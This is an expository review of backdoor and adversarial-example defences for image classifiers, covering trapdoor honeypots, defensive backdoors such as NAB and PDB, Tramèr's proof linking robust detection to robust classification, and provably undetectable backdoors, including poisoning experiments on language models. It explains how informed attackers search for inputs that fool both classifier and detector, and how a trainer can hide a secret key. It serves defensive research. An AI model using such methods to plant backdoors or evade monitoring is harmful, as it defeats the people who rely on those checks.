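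Yang and colleagues first explain their solution for a linear classifier, which scores an input $y$ for class $k$ as $w_k \cdot y$. They assume that $w_k$ is a weighted sum of the class's clean training examples, plus a part that comes from the trigger if $k$ is the attacker's target class. They then restrict the search to inputs at right angles to all the clean examples of the class. Every such input scores zero for an ordinary class, but for the target class its score depends on the part of the trigger that is also at right angles to the clean examples.

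Suppose an ordinary class has a weight vector of length 4, and the target class's weight vector is the sum of a natural part of length 3 and a perpendicular trigger part of length 2. Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is 4 for the ordinary class and $\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.6$ for the target, so an unrestricted search picks the wrong class. After the restriction, the highest scores are 0 for the ordinary class and 2 for the target.

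Real networks aren't linear, and their classes share features. Yang and colleagues therefore use 10 clean images per class to learn which internal features matter for that class, and they add a penalty to the detector's search when it activates those features. They tested this penalty with several existing detectors. The best version was based on MMBD, which searches for the input that maximises the gap between one class's score and the highest score of any other class.

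The tests used 10 clean and 10 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each attack, with five runs of each detector per model. Each attack used a poison rate close to the lowest at which it still worked. The penalty raised MMBD's detection rate from 66% to 96% for a BadNets patch that sends one class to another and was added to 0.1% of the training data, and from 68% to 100% for a single-pixel trigger. False alarms on clean models fell from 14% to 4%. Detection of WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, rose only from 0% to 20%.

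Yang and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and builds the trigger from the target class's own features. With a trigger made from a dog's face and "dog" as the target class, the detector still identified at least 90% of the backdoored models. This is encouraging, but it covers only one target class and one way of building such a trigger. The linear argument implies that there would be nothing to detect if a trigger lay entirely within the target's natural features.

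### Many patterns, one backdoor

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that training a model to ignore a known trigger isn't enough to repair it. In their account, a trigger moves an input's internal features into a region that the model associates with the attacker's class. Because the network compresses many different images into similar features, other patterns can move inputs into the same region.

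They found such alternative triggers for several attacks, datasets and networks. Existing repair methods often reduced the original trigger's success rate to about chance, but the alternatives still changed the labels of most images.

It is less certain whether these patterns use the backdoor. Abad and colleagues compute them separately for each input, as in an ordinary adversarial attack, and allow fairly large changes to the pixels. A standard targeted attack without guidance from the backdoor often did about as well. Some of the patterns' success may therefore come from the general weakness of image classifiers to perturbations, which a backdoor repair isn't meant to fix. To counter this possibility, they steer the search along the direction in which the original trigger moves the features. A single alternative pattern that worked on most images would be much stronger evidence that the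 backdoor is involved, but they leave that for future work.

If Abad and colleagues are right, watching the internal features is a better defense than looking for a particular pattern in the pixels, since different triggers would move inputs to the same region of feature space. Their results also give a defender who still has the training data a reason to remove the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch. Abad and colleagues tested repairs to models that had already learned the backdoor, whereas Tran and colleagues trained a new network after removing most of the poisoned examples, so it had few left to learn the backdoor from.

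## Planting a known weakness so that attacks reveal themselves

The detectors described so far have to infer how a malicious input affects the target model. A defender who controls the training can choose that effect in advance. In *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) train a backdoor into their own classifier, expecting attackers to find and use it. They call the backdoor a trapdoor and compare it to a honeypot, a decoy system that security staff set up for intruders to break into.

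### Why an attack should land on the trapdoor

A trapdoor for class $t$ is a pattern $\Delta$ that makes the model output $t$ on any picture. The defender chooses some pixel values $\delta$ and mixes them faintly into part of the image:

$$x + \Delta := (1-m)\,x + m\,\delta.$$

The mask $m$ is 0.1 inside one or more small squares and 0 elsewhere. The defender then trains the model to minimise

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, L(\theta, x+\Delta, t).$$

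The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures, and the second trains it to output $t$ whenever the pattern is present. A backdoor attacker trains a model in much the same way, but here the defender knows the pattern and keeps it secret.

Suppose someone attacks the finished model by searching for a small change that lowers the loss for $t$. Training has made the model respond strongly to a faint pattern on every kind of picture, so a change that imitates the pattern's effect should lower the loss quickly, and a search that follows the gradient should head towards the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch in which the trapdoor adds a deep new dip to the loss, but the sketch is hypothetical rather than measured.

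The detector checks internal features, so an attack can be detected without reproducing the squares, as long as it produces similar features. The PGD attacks in the tests couldn't have reproduced the squares, because they could change a pixel by only 8 of the 255 brightness levels, and mixing 10% white into a black pixel changes it by about 25.

### Comparing an input with the trapdoor's signature

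After training, the defender adds the trapdoor to many pictures from other classes and averages the resulting internal features $g$. This average is the trapdoor's signature:

$$S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x+\Delta)\big].$$

When the model assigns a new input $x'$ to class $t$, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the input's features and the signature:

$$\cos\big(g(x'), S_\Delta\big) = \frac{g(x')\cdot S_\Delta}{\|g(x')\|\,\|S_\Delta\|}.$$

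The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the signature is $(3, 4, 0)$, an input with features $(6, 8, 1)$ scores 0.995 and one with features $(4, 0, 3)$ scores 0.48. The detector flags inputs that score above a threshold, which the defender sets from the scores of clean images.

To protect every class, the defender plants a different trapdoor for each one. Shan and colleagues made each trapdoor from five small squares with random positions and brightness. They compared each input only with the signature for its predicted class.

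Lee and colleagues' detector flags anything far from clean inputs, so it can flag an unusual but harmless picture. A trapdoor detector instead looks for one known direction in feature space, fixed during training, so the defender doesn't have to guess what malicious features look like.

### What the theorem proves

Shan and colleagues support the design with a theorem. Suppose that adding the trapdoor produces class $t$ with probability at least $1-\mu$. Let $A(x)$ be an attacked version of $x$ whose features are close to those of the trapdoored version:

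$$\cos\big(g(A(x)),\, g(x+\Delta)\big) \ge \sigma, \qquad \sigma \text{ close to } 1.$$

Then the attack also succeeds with probability at least $1-\mu$. If the attacker's pictures come from a different distribution than the defender's, the guarantee falls to $1-\mu-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any single event. For example, with $\mu = 0.03$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the guarantee is 92%.

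An attack that meets this condition should be caught, since its features resemble the signature. But the theorem shows that attacks resembling the trapdoor succeed, while reliable detection requires the converse, that successful attacks resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved attackers will always follow the trapdoor, and they rely on experiments instead. In the proof, they also treat two feature vectors as nearly equal when their cosine similarity is close to 1, although cosine similarity ignores the vectors' lengths. The theorem therefore explains why attackers can exploit a trapdoor, but it doesn't guarantee that their attacks will be detected.

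### Results against attackers who don't know about the trapdoor

The experiments used four image datasets and six attacks: the gradient-sign step, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, Elastic Net, SPSA and BPDA. Elastic Net is similar to Carlini–Wagner but measures perturbation size differently. SPSA takes small random steps instead of computing gradients. BPDA approximates the gradient where part of a model has none, but a trapdoored model is an ordinary network, so BPDA should behave much like PGD here.

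The table gives the results with a trapdoor for every class and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Images | Classes | Clean accuracy without trapdoors | Clean accuracy with trapdoors | Attacks detected, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 94.1–100% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 95.6–98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 94.0–100% |
| Faces | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 94.8–100% |

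The trapdoors reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point, even with 1,283 of them in one model. Training took up to 50% longer. At a false positive rate of 2%, the detector caught at least 88.3% of attacks. These are strong results, but even 2% is too high for screening live inputs.

In the most informative experiment, a control, Shan and colleagues compared attacks on a trapdoored traffic-sign model with attacks on the original model. Attacked images were clearly more similar to the trapdoor's features than clean images were in the trapdoored model, but there was no clear difference in the original. The trapdoor had therefore changed what the attacks found, as the argument predicts.

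The trapdoor detector also did better than earlier detectors on the same attacks. Its average detection rate was 97% or 98% on each collection, compared with 93% to 95% for MagNet and 85% to 92% for a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality. When the Carlini–Wagner attack was set to produce very confident wrong answers, the dimensionality detector caught fewer than 2% of attacks, while the trapdoor detector caught at least 97%. More confident attacks push further towards the target class, which Shan and colleagues suggest makes them more likely to follow the trapdoor.

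The signature can come from layers other than the last hidden one. In the traffic-sign model, about 900 units chosen at random from any layers after the first two were enough to detect over 96% of attacks. A defender can therefore easily keep changing which units the detector uses.

### Attackers who know about the trapdoor

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who know that the model has trapdoors, including some who know the exact patterns. Such an attacker can remove the trapdoors from a copy of the model, attack the copy, and send the resulting inputs to the real model. The detector missed most of these attacks, but at most 6.7% of them fooled the trapdoored model. Even when the attacker had the original model from before the trapdoors were added, at most 3% did.

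The experiment doesn't show that planting the trapdoor removed the natural weaknesses. The attacks had to produce one particular wrong class on a second network, which is difficult even without a trapdoor, and Shan and colleagues don't report how often the same attacks transfer between two ordinary models. Nakkiran's PGD perturbations transferred to a new network 52.1% of the time, so the trapdoor may well have made a difference, but the two experiments used different networks and settings.

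Attacks that targeted the trapdoored model directly while avoiding the signature were far more effective. An outside researcher designed two such attacks shortly before publication, and Shan and colleagues report that both broke the basic defence. Planting several trapdoors per class and randomly changing the units in the signature made these attacks less successful but didn't stop them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the original tests with informed attackers as significant results on robustness, which could lead readers to think the defence had held up.

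These failures occur because the method assumes that an attacker's search will find the planted weakness rather than a natural one, such as the non-robust features that any ordinary classifier learns. Suppose the trapdoor gives a route to the target class with a perturbation of length 1, and the nearest natural weakness needs length 2. A search for the smallest perturbation will find the trapdoor. But if the attacker can use perturbations up to length 3, the natural weakness is also within reach, and an attacker who knows about the trapdoor has a good reason to use it. The defender could prevent this only by making every natural weakness require a perturbation larger than the attacker's limit, and a model that robust would have much less need of a detector.

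### A harmless backdoor that overrides the attacker's

The trapdoor is meant for a model whose owner has clean training data and worries about adversarial perturbations. It isn't designed for a backdoor that someone else has already put in the data, and there is no reason why that attacker's trigger should produce features like the trapdoor's signature. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, address this problem by planting a backdoor of their own, which changes the model's answer when the attacker's trigger is present rather than attracting attacks.

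The method, called NAB (non-adversarial backdoor), has four steps.

1. Use an existing detector to pick out a small set of suspicious training examples, usually 5% of the data.
2. Estimate the correct label of each one with a separate model.
3. If the estimate differs from the given label, replace the label and add a stamp, a black square of 2 × 2 pixels in the upper left corner.
4. Train on the resulting data in the ordinary way, and add the stamp to every input at test time.

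Suppose the attacker has put a trigger on pictures of dogs and labelled them "cat". The model still learns to answer "cat" when the trigger appears without the stamp. But the training data also includes dogs with both the trigger and the stamp, labelled "dog", so the model learns that the stamp cancels the trigger. On a clean picture, the stamp should change very little.

On CIFAR-10, NAB reduced the average success rate of five backdoor attacks from 99.45% to 0.52%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.02% to 92.44%. Two earlier defences left success rates of 2.67% and 3.90% and lowered accuracy to about 90% and 89%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, NAB reduced the average success rate of three attacks from 99.61% to 0.87%.

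NAB kept the attack success rate low on CIFAR-10, but the model still classified only 72.95% of triggered pictures correctly, because many of the estimated labels it had learned from were wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore add a detector that classifies each input with and without the stamp and rejects it if the two answers differ. The detector rejected 94.37% of triggered pictures and 3.39% of clean ones, and the model would have misclassified most of those clean pictures anyway. Together, the model and detector either correctly classified or rejected 99.39% of triggered pictures.

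This detector flags predictions that change, whereas STRIP and SCALE-UP flag unusually stable ones. The defender has trained the model so that one particular disturbance changes its predictions for triggered inputs but not for clean ones.

### What the harmless backdoor depends on

NAB has to find enough of the poisoned examples to work, though it can miss some. In one test with a BadNets trigger on 20% of the training data, the attack succeeded 78.72% of the time when NAB treated 1% of the data as suspicious, and 1.29% of the time when it treated 5% as suspicious. Flagging too much data can lower accuracy on clean inputs, which fell from 94.55% to 91.23% when only 1% of the data was poisoned and NAB treated 10% as suspicious. NAB therefore faces the same difficulties as other methods that search a training set, including attacks that hide the separation between poisoned and clean features.

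The attacker's backdoor also remains in the model. Liu and colleagues found that pictures with the trigger but not the stamp still formed separate groups in the internal features, and that adding the stamp moved them back among the clean pictures. Anyone who uses the model without the stamp is still exposed to the original attack.

NAB did less well in an independent test. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, Wei, Zha and Wu (2024) ran it against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Six had a success rate of at most 2.16%, but the seventh, BPP, still succeeded 76.94% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, with a different type of network, the attacks succeeded 99.25% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell to 30.96%, from 71.07% without a defence. NAB's first step probably selected mostly clean pictures, which would both damage accuracy and leave the attack intact.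 Wei and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully.

Their method, PDB, works without searching for poisoned examples. It uses a trusted clean set, which in the main tests was a tenth the size of the training data. The defender adds a defensive trigger to each image in this set and moves its label up by one class. At test time, the defender adds the trigger to every input and moves the predicted class back down by one. The trigger uses a pixel value of 2, but ordinary images only go up to 1, so an attacker can't put the trigger in an image file. This would also stop an attacker from adding poisoned examples that teach the model to ignore the trigger, an attack that might work against NAB's plain black square.

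PDB reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 95.03% to 0.71%, with a clean accuracy of 91.36%. On Tiny ImageNet the success rate was 0.00%. However, shifting the labels could produce rates this low even if the attacker's trigger still controlled the model. If the trigger forces the model to output class 0, moving the answer back by one gives class 9, which is wrong but doesn't count as a successful attack. The share of triggered pictures that get their correct label is a better measure. Wei and colleagues offer some evidence that the defensive trigger does override the attacker's. For a BadNets attack, adding the defensive trigger greatly reduced the changes that the attacker's trigger caused in the model's internal activations.

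## Why a detector can fail together with the classifier it protects

The trapdoor detector caught nearly every attack until attackers searched for inputs that both fooled the classifier and avoided the trapdoor's signature. The same kind of search could also defeat any detector that uses the target model's internal features.

### One search with two conditions

It is tempting to think of the classifier and the detector as two locks on a door. Suppose ordinary attacks fool the classifier 90% of the time and the detector misses 5% of them. An attacker who ignores the detector then succeeds about 4.5% of the time. But an informed attacker doesn't have to rely on luck. Out of all the permitted perturbations, this attacker needs only one that satisfies

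$$f(x+\delta) = t, \qquad s(x+\delta) \le \tau, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $f$ gives the label, $t$ is the wrong class, $s$ is the anomaly score and $\tau$ is the detector's threshold.

Sharing features with the target model makes this search easier. The detector's score has the form $s(x) = D(\phi(x))$, where $\phi(x)$ stands for the internal features and $D$ for whatever the detector does with them. The target model computes its score for class $t$ from the same features, as $z_t(x) = C_t(\phi(x))$. By the chain rule,

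$$\nabla_x s = J_\phi(x)^{\top}\,\nabla D, \qquad \nabla_x z_t = J_\phi(x)^{\top}\,\nabla C_t.$$

The matrix $J_\phi(x)$ describes how strongly each pixel affects each feature. It appears in both gradients, so the detector shares the classifier's sensitivity to pixel changes. If tiny pixel changes can change the features a lot, the attacker can use them to change the label and also to lower the anomaly score.

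The earlier linear example, with 3,072 input values and changes of up to $8/255$, shows how far an attacker can shift the classifier and the detector at once. Let the label depend on $w \cdot x$ and the anomaly score on $u \cdot x$, where all the weights have size $1/\sqrt{3072}$ and the signs of $w$ and $u$ agree at exactly half of the input values. An attacker who targets only the label can raise $w \cdot x$ by 1.74 without changing $u \cdot x$. Changing only the input values where the signs differ raises $w \cdot x$ by 0.87 and also lowers $u \cdot x$ by 0.87. This halves the effect on the label, but both shifts are still almost 30 times what random noise would typically produce.

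The detector stops the attack only if the two goals conflict. If $u$ and $w$ were the same vector, for instance, no perturbation could raise one sum and lower the other. A defender needs the goals to conflict for every permitted perturbation that changes the label, but tests with ordinary attacks can show this only for the perturbations those attacks find.

In the extreme case, the attacker gives the tampered image exactly the same internal features as some clean image from class $t$. Any detector $D$ that reads only those features must then give both images the same score. Reading several layers makes an exact match harder, but all the layers depend on the same pixels. NoiSec is a partial exception because it runs the target model on the residual, so the attacker has to control the features of two different inputs. However, its one "adaptive" test varied only the strength of the perturbation.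 GraphRectify was tested against informed attackers, with mixed results.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found ten published detectors inadequate against attackers who knew about them.

### A robust detector would give us a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason to expect such failures than any design flaws in the ten detectors. He proved that a detector that withstands every attack up to a certain size can, in principle, be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack up to half that size.

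Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Rejecting the clean image $x$ counts as a failure, because otherwise a system that rejected every input would be perfectly robust.

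From such a system he constructs a classifier that always gives a label.

1. Run the system on the input $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that input. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. The search in the second step can't come back empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

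$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The system is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$, so it can't accept $x'$ and give it the wrong label. The label the search returns is therefore correct. This works for every image on which the original system is robust, so if the system is robust on 75% of images at distance $\epsilon$, the new classifier is robust on at least 75% at distance $\epsilon/2$.

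The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer valid message. Tramèr's classifier treats a rejected image as a damaged message and searches for a valid one nearby.

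Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be used to build a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Suppose it accepted a tampered image $\hat x$, at distance $\epsilon$ from $x$, with a wrong label. The classifier would then give that wrong label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, including the midpoint between $\hat x$ and $x$. But the midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where a robust classifier gives the correct label, so this cannot happen. However, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

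Tramèr's classifier is far too slow to use in practice, because the inputs that a neural network accepts form an irregular region and there is no known efficient way to search all of it. Tramèr argues that even a classifier this slow would be surprising, and so would a detector that implies one, because the construction needs no extra training data and data seem to be what robust classifiers lack. Adversarial training can already make a network resist attacks on every CIFAR-10 training image, but the network does much worse on new images, and no one knows how to close that gap with more computation. This part of the argument depends on what researchers currently know how to do and isn't proved, but it seems reasonable.

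### What the published results would imply

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he used the bound

$$\text{robust error} \le \text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate} + \text{clean error}.$$

This can count the same failure twice, so it tends to understate the robustness that a detector's results imply. Even so, the results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time.

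Two of the 12 are detectors that compare internal features with clean ones. The results for the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 20/255 per pixel. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 81% at 10/255, where the best known classifier reached 59%. The gap was much smaller for the kernel-density detector of Feinman and colleagues, with an implied accuracy of 43% and a best known accuracy of 36%. One of the most striking CIFAR-10 cases was a 2019 detector whose claims implied 75% accuracy for perturbations of length 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%.

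The main reason for these implausible figures is that most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks. But testing against an informed attacker isn't enough if the attack is weak. One 2021 detector for handwritten digits missed at most 5% of such attacks, at a false positive rate of up to 20%, with perturbations of length up to 8.9. Tramèr points out that 8.9 is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. The attacker could often have replaced a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector should flag. A properly run attack would have reduced the detector to chance, so the paper's attack must have missed perturbations that would have worked.

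Certified defences don't have this problem, because they come with a proof that no attack of a given size can succeed. Their results agree closely with the theorem. One certified classifier was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both perturbation sizes were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. These results suggest that a defender who can reject inputs can handle perturbations about twice as large, which is useful but far from a solution.

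### What the theorem leaves open

Tramèr defines robustness by the worst permitted input for each image, so the theorem doesn't limit how well a detector can do on average against a fixed set of attacks. The Mahalanobis detector may catch nearly all single-step attacks, but that doesn't show it would catch other kinds. To make his comparison, Tramèr had to treat results against fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case. He left out papers that reported only an AUROC because he couldn't get a useful bound from it. NoiSec's main results are average AUROCs against fixed attacks, so the theorem doesn't contradict them, but it gives a reason to doubt that they would hold against an attacker who searched for NoiSec's worst case.

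The definition also counts a dangerous input against the detector even if no real attacker would find it. An attacker who can't see the detector's weights or query it freely may never find a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector. A detector can therefore fail by Tramèr's standard and still protect a system whose attackers have limited access, though how much it protects depends on what they can learn or guess about it.

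For some artificial tasks, no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier, under cryptographic assumptions. The theorem also doesn't rule out an efficient robust detector for these tasks, because the classifier it constructs from the detector is inefficient.

The theorem also doesn't apply to patches. A patch attack can change the pixels in one small region by any amount, and its size is usually measured by the area of that region. If one patch turns $x$ into $\hat x$ and another patch in the opposite corner turns $\hat x$ into $x'$, then $x$ and $x'$ differ in two distant places, and no single patch of twice the area covers both. This violates the triangle inequality, which the proof needs. Many backdoor triggers are patches, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether they are detectable.

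### Detectors that don't consult the target model

Tramèr's proof applies regardless of where the detector gets its information. A detector with its own network, trained on its own data, faces the same limit if the attacker knows its weights and can therefore add its gradient to the search.

A separate detector could still help against an attacker who knows the target model but not the detector. If the detector uses the target's internal features, this attacker already has most of it and can estimate the rest from public images. If the detector is separate, the attacker has to build a substitute and rely on the perturbation transferring to the real one. Perturbations often transfer when the detector is another image classifier, because networks trained on the same pictures tend to learn the same non-robust features. A detector that does something other than classify objects is therefore a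 better candidate.

In *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained a network $G$ to take an image $x$ and output the perturbation it contains, which should be zero for a clean image. A second network then decides whether the extracted pattern came from an attack. Neither step queries the target model $f$, but the detector still depends on $f$ through training, because part of the loss rewards $G$ when $f$ gives $x - G(x)$ the same label as the original image.

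The detector was trained on three attacks against one ImageNet classifier and tested on the same attacks against three classifiers. It was right on 99.95% to 100% of images, though Dong and colleagues had strengthened the perturbations for this comparison, which presumably helped the detector. A rival that used the target model's gradients did equally well, but one that used the target model's activations was right on 78% to 93% of images, so access to the target model did not guarantee an advantage.

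The results were much worse when the attack changed. On CIFAR-10, a version trained only on Carlini–Wagner perturbations recognised nearly all such perturbations, whichever classifier they targeted. Its accuracy on PGD and DeepFool was 50%, which is chance on a half-clean test set. A version trained on PGD did well on Carlini–Wagner but scored only 51% to 55% on DeepFool.

The successes and failures of Dong and colleagues' detector suggest that it learned the texture a particular attack algorithm leaves behind. An informed attacker could change the algorithm. Dong and colleagues see their experiments as support for the view that perturbations are predictive, non-robust features, but if the detector had learned features that many classifiers share, some of that knowledge should have helped with every attack on those classifiers. Even so, subtracting the extracted pattern raised one CIFAR-10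 classifier's accuracy from 19.4% to 67.6%, about the same as on the original images, so the network had found the part of the perturbation that mattered. Dong and colleagues tested the detector's robustness only by adding random noise to clean images, not against an attacker who knew about it.

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and leaves the target model out of training too. It describes an image with 51 statistics and passes them to a small conventional classifier. Nine statistics summarise how much fine and coarse detail the image contains. Another 39 describe how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and in which directions. Two measure edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

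When the training and test attacks were the same, FeatureLens was right on 97.8% to 99.85% of images. On attacks it hadn't seen, it was right on 86.17% to 99.6%. In the same tests, a detector that used the target model's activation patterns was right on 98% to 99% of images from familiar attacks, but only about 85% on average when the attack changed. FeatureLens's 51 simple statistics therefore generalised better than the target model's activations. This is some evidence against the idea that the attacked model is the best place to look for signs of an attack, though it is one comparison, run by FeatureLens's developers.

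Some of FeatureLens's errors on new attacks came from a badly placed threshold. In the worst case, its accuracy was 86.17% but its AUROC was still 0.992, meaning it had ranked nearly all the attacked images above the clean ones. In a separate test on images designed to make vision-language models comply with harmful requests, accuracy fell from 98.2% with unlimited perturbations to 86.8% when they were limited to 16/255. Fainter perturbations would probably be even harder to detect.

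Yang and colleagues offer two theorems in support of FeatureLens, but neither shows that it can withstand an informed attacker. The first states that the squared distance between the statistics of the clean and attacked images is at least the sum of the squared differences in two of those statistics. This is true of any two lists of numbers, and the sum may be zero. The second states that a straight boundary can separate a clean image from its attacked version if their statistics differ enough. It doesn't show that one boundary works for all images, or that the attacker must change the statistics.

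These tests did not include informed attackers either. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and for small changes, holding 51 smooth quantities fixed rules out at most 51 directions, leaving the attacker all the others. Fooling the classifier within the size limit might still be hard, but someone has to try it to find out. Until then, the evidence for independent detectors, like the evidence for NoiSec, shows only that they work well on attacks that ignore them. Independence removes the weakness a detector would share with the classifier, but it does not by itself make the detector robust.

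### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Khaddaj and colleagues doubted that triggers can be told apart from natural features when an attacker poisons the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, reached a more drastic conclusion about an attacker who runs the training. In their scenario, a customer such as a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly.

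Certain backdoors of this kind are provably undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power. More precisely, no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The guarantees depend on what the customer can inspect.

| What the customer can use | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
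| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Sparse PCA (principal component analysis) is the problem of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates and in which the data vary slightly more than in other directions.

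Under the first guarantee, the customer can't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, but someone who reads the weights might notice a suspicious mechanism in the model. The other two guarantees hold even against a customer who reads everything. They cover every efficient detector, including spectral signatures and methods not yet invented. They also mean that if an honest training method produced a perfectly robust classifier, a dishonest company with such a backdoor could deliver one that no efficient test could distinguish from it, but that had an adversarial example next to every input.

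Networks with one layer of random features differ greatly from the image classifiers that companies use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee that customers who can read the weights still can't detect the backdoor. The extension covers pre-trained image classifiers with many layers and again assumes that sparse PCA is hard.

Ordinary data poisoning may still be detectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues say the success of spectral signatures suggests that it is. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker with a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, where the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The paper proves that the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The model has to learn the rule from the poisoned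 examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The argument applies only if the defender already has representative, correctly labelled examples of triggered and clean inputs, which a defender who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from noticing that a model has a backdoor.

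### Finding the model or flagging the input

The undetectability proofs describe a customer who examines a finished model without seeing a triggered input. A detector such as STRIP has an easier task because it receives the suspicious input. A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to detect when someone uses it.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this second task as a game. The attacker picks an honest function $f$ from a class of functions. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from the ordinary distribution of inputs. Next, the attacker picks a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class, which must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but can differ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say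 which pair it received.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. If $d = 100$ and the backdoor affects one input in 100,000, then $d\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the defender nearly always wins, unless the constant is large.

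The defender wins by learning the function again. It labels a small random sample of inputs with the function it received, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. Because the backdoor is rare, the sample will probably miss it, and the prediction will match the honest function's label. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the received function's own label for the input, the input is probably a trigger.

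A defender with limited computing power can do the same for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues also show, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient strategy works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can carry out any efficient computation. The same worry applies to neural networks in general because they are so flexible. Ordinary training may produce only functions with more structure, though, so the result doesn't rule out defending the networks people actually train.

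The random choice of trigger matters too. Christiano and colleagues found that if the attacker could choose the trigger, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy. Real attackers choose their triggers, such as stickers and patterns, but they usually need one that works on many images. This gives the defender regularities that a single random input doesn't have.

A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's outputs, so that a small change to the input can't alter the result much. It works if the noise is clearly larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and adding more noise lowers accuracy. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that, for some functions without any structure,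 a defender who can only query the model can't repair it more efficiently than by learning the function again from clean data.

### How researchers test backdoor defences

A defender choosing among existing methods has to rely on published tests. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences in AI and security. About 58% of the defences considered an adaptive attacker, with about 55% doing so at the AI conferences and 67% at the security ones. These figures are higher than the detectors discussed so far might suggest, but they include every paper that considered such an attacker, however weak the attack, so the digit detector that Tramèr criticised would have counted towards them.

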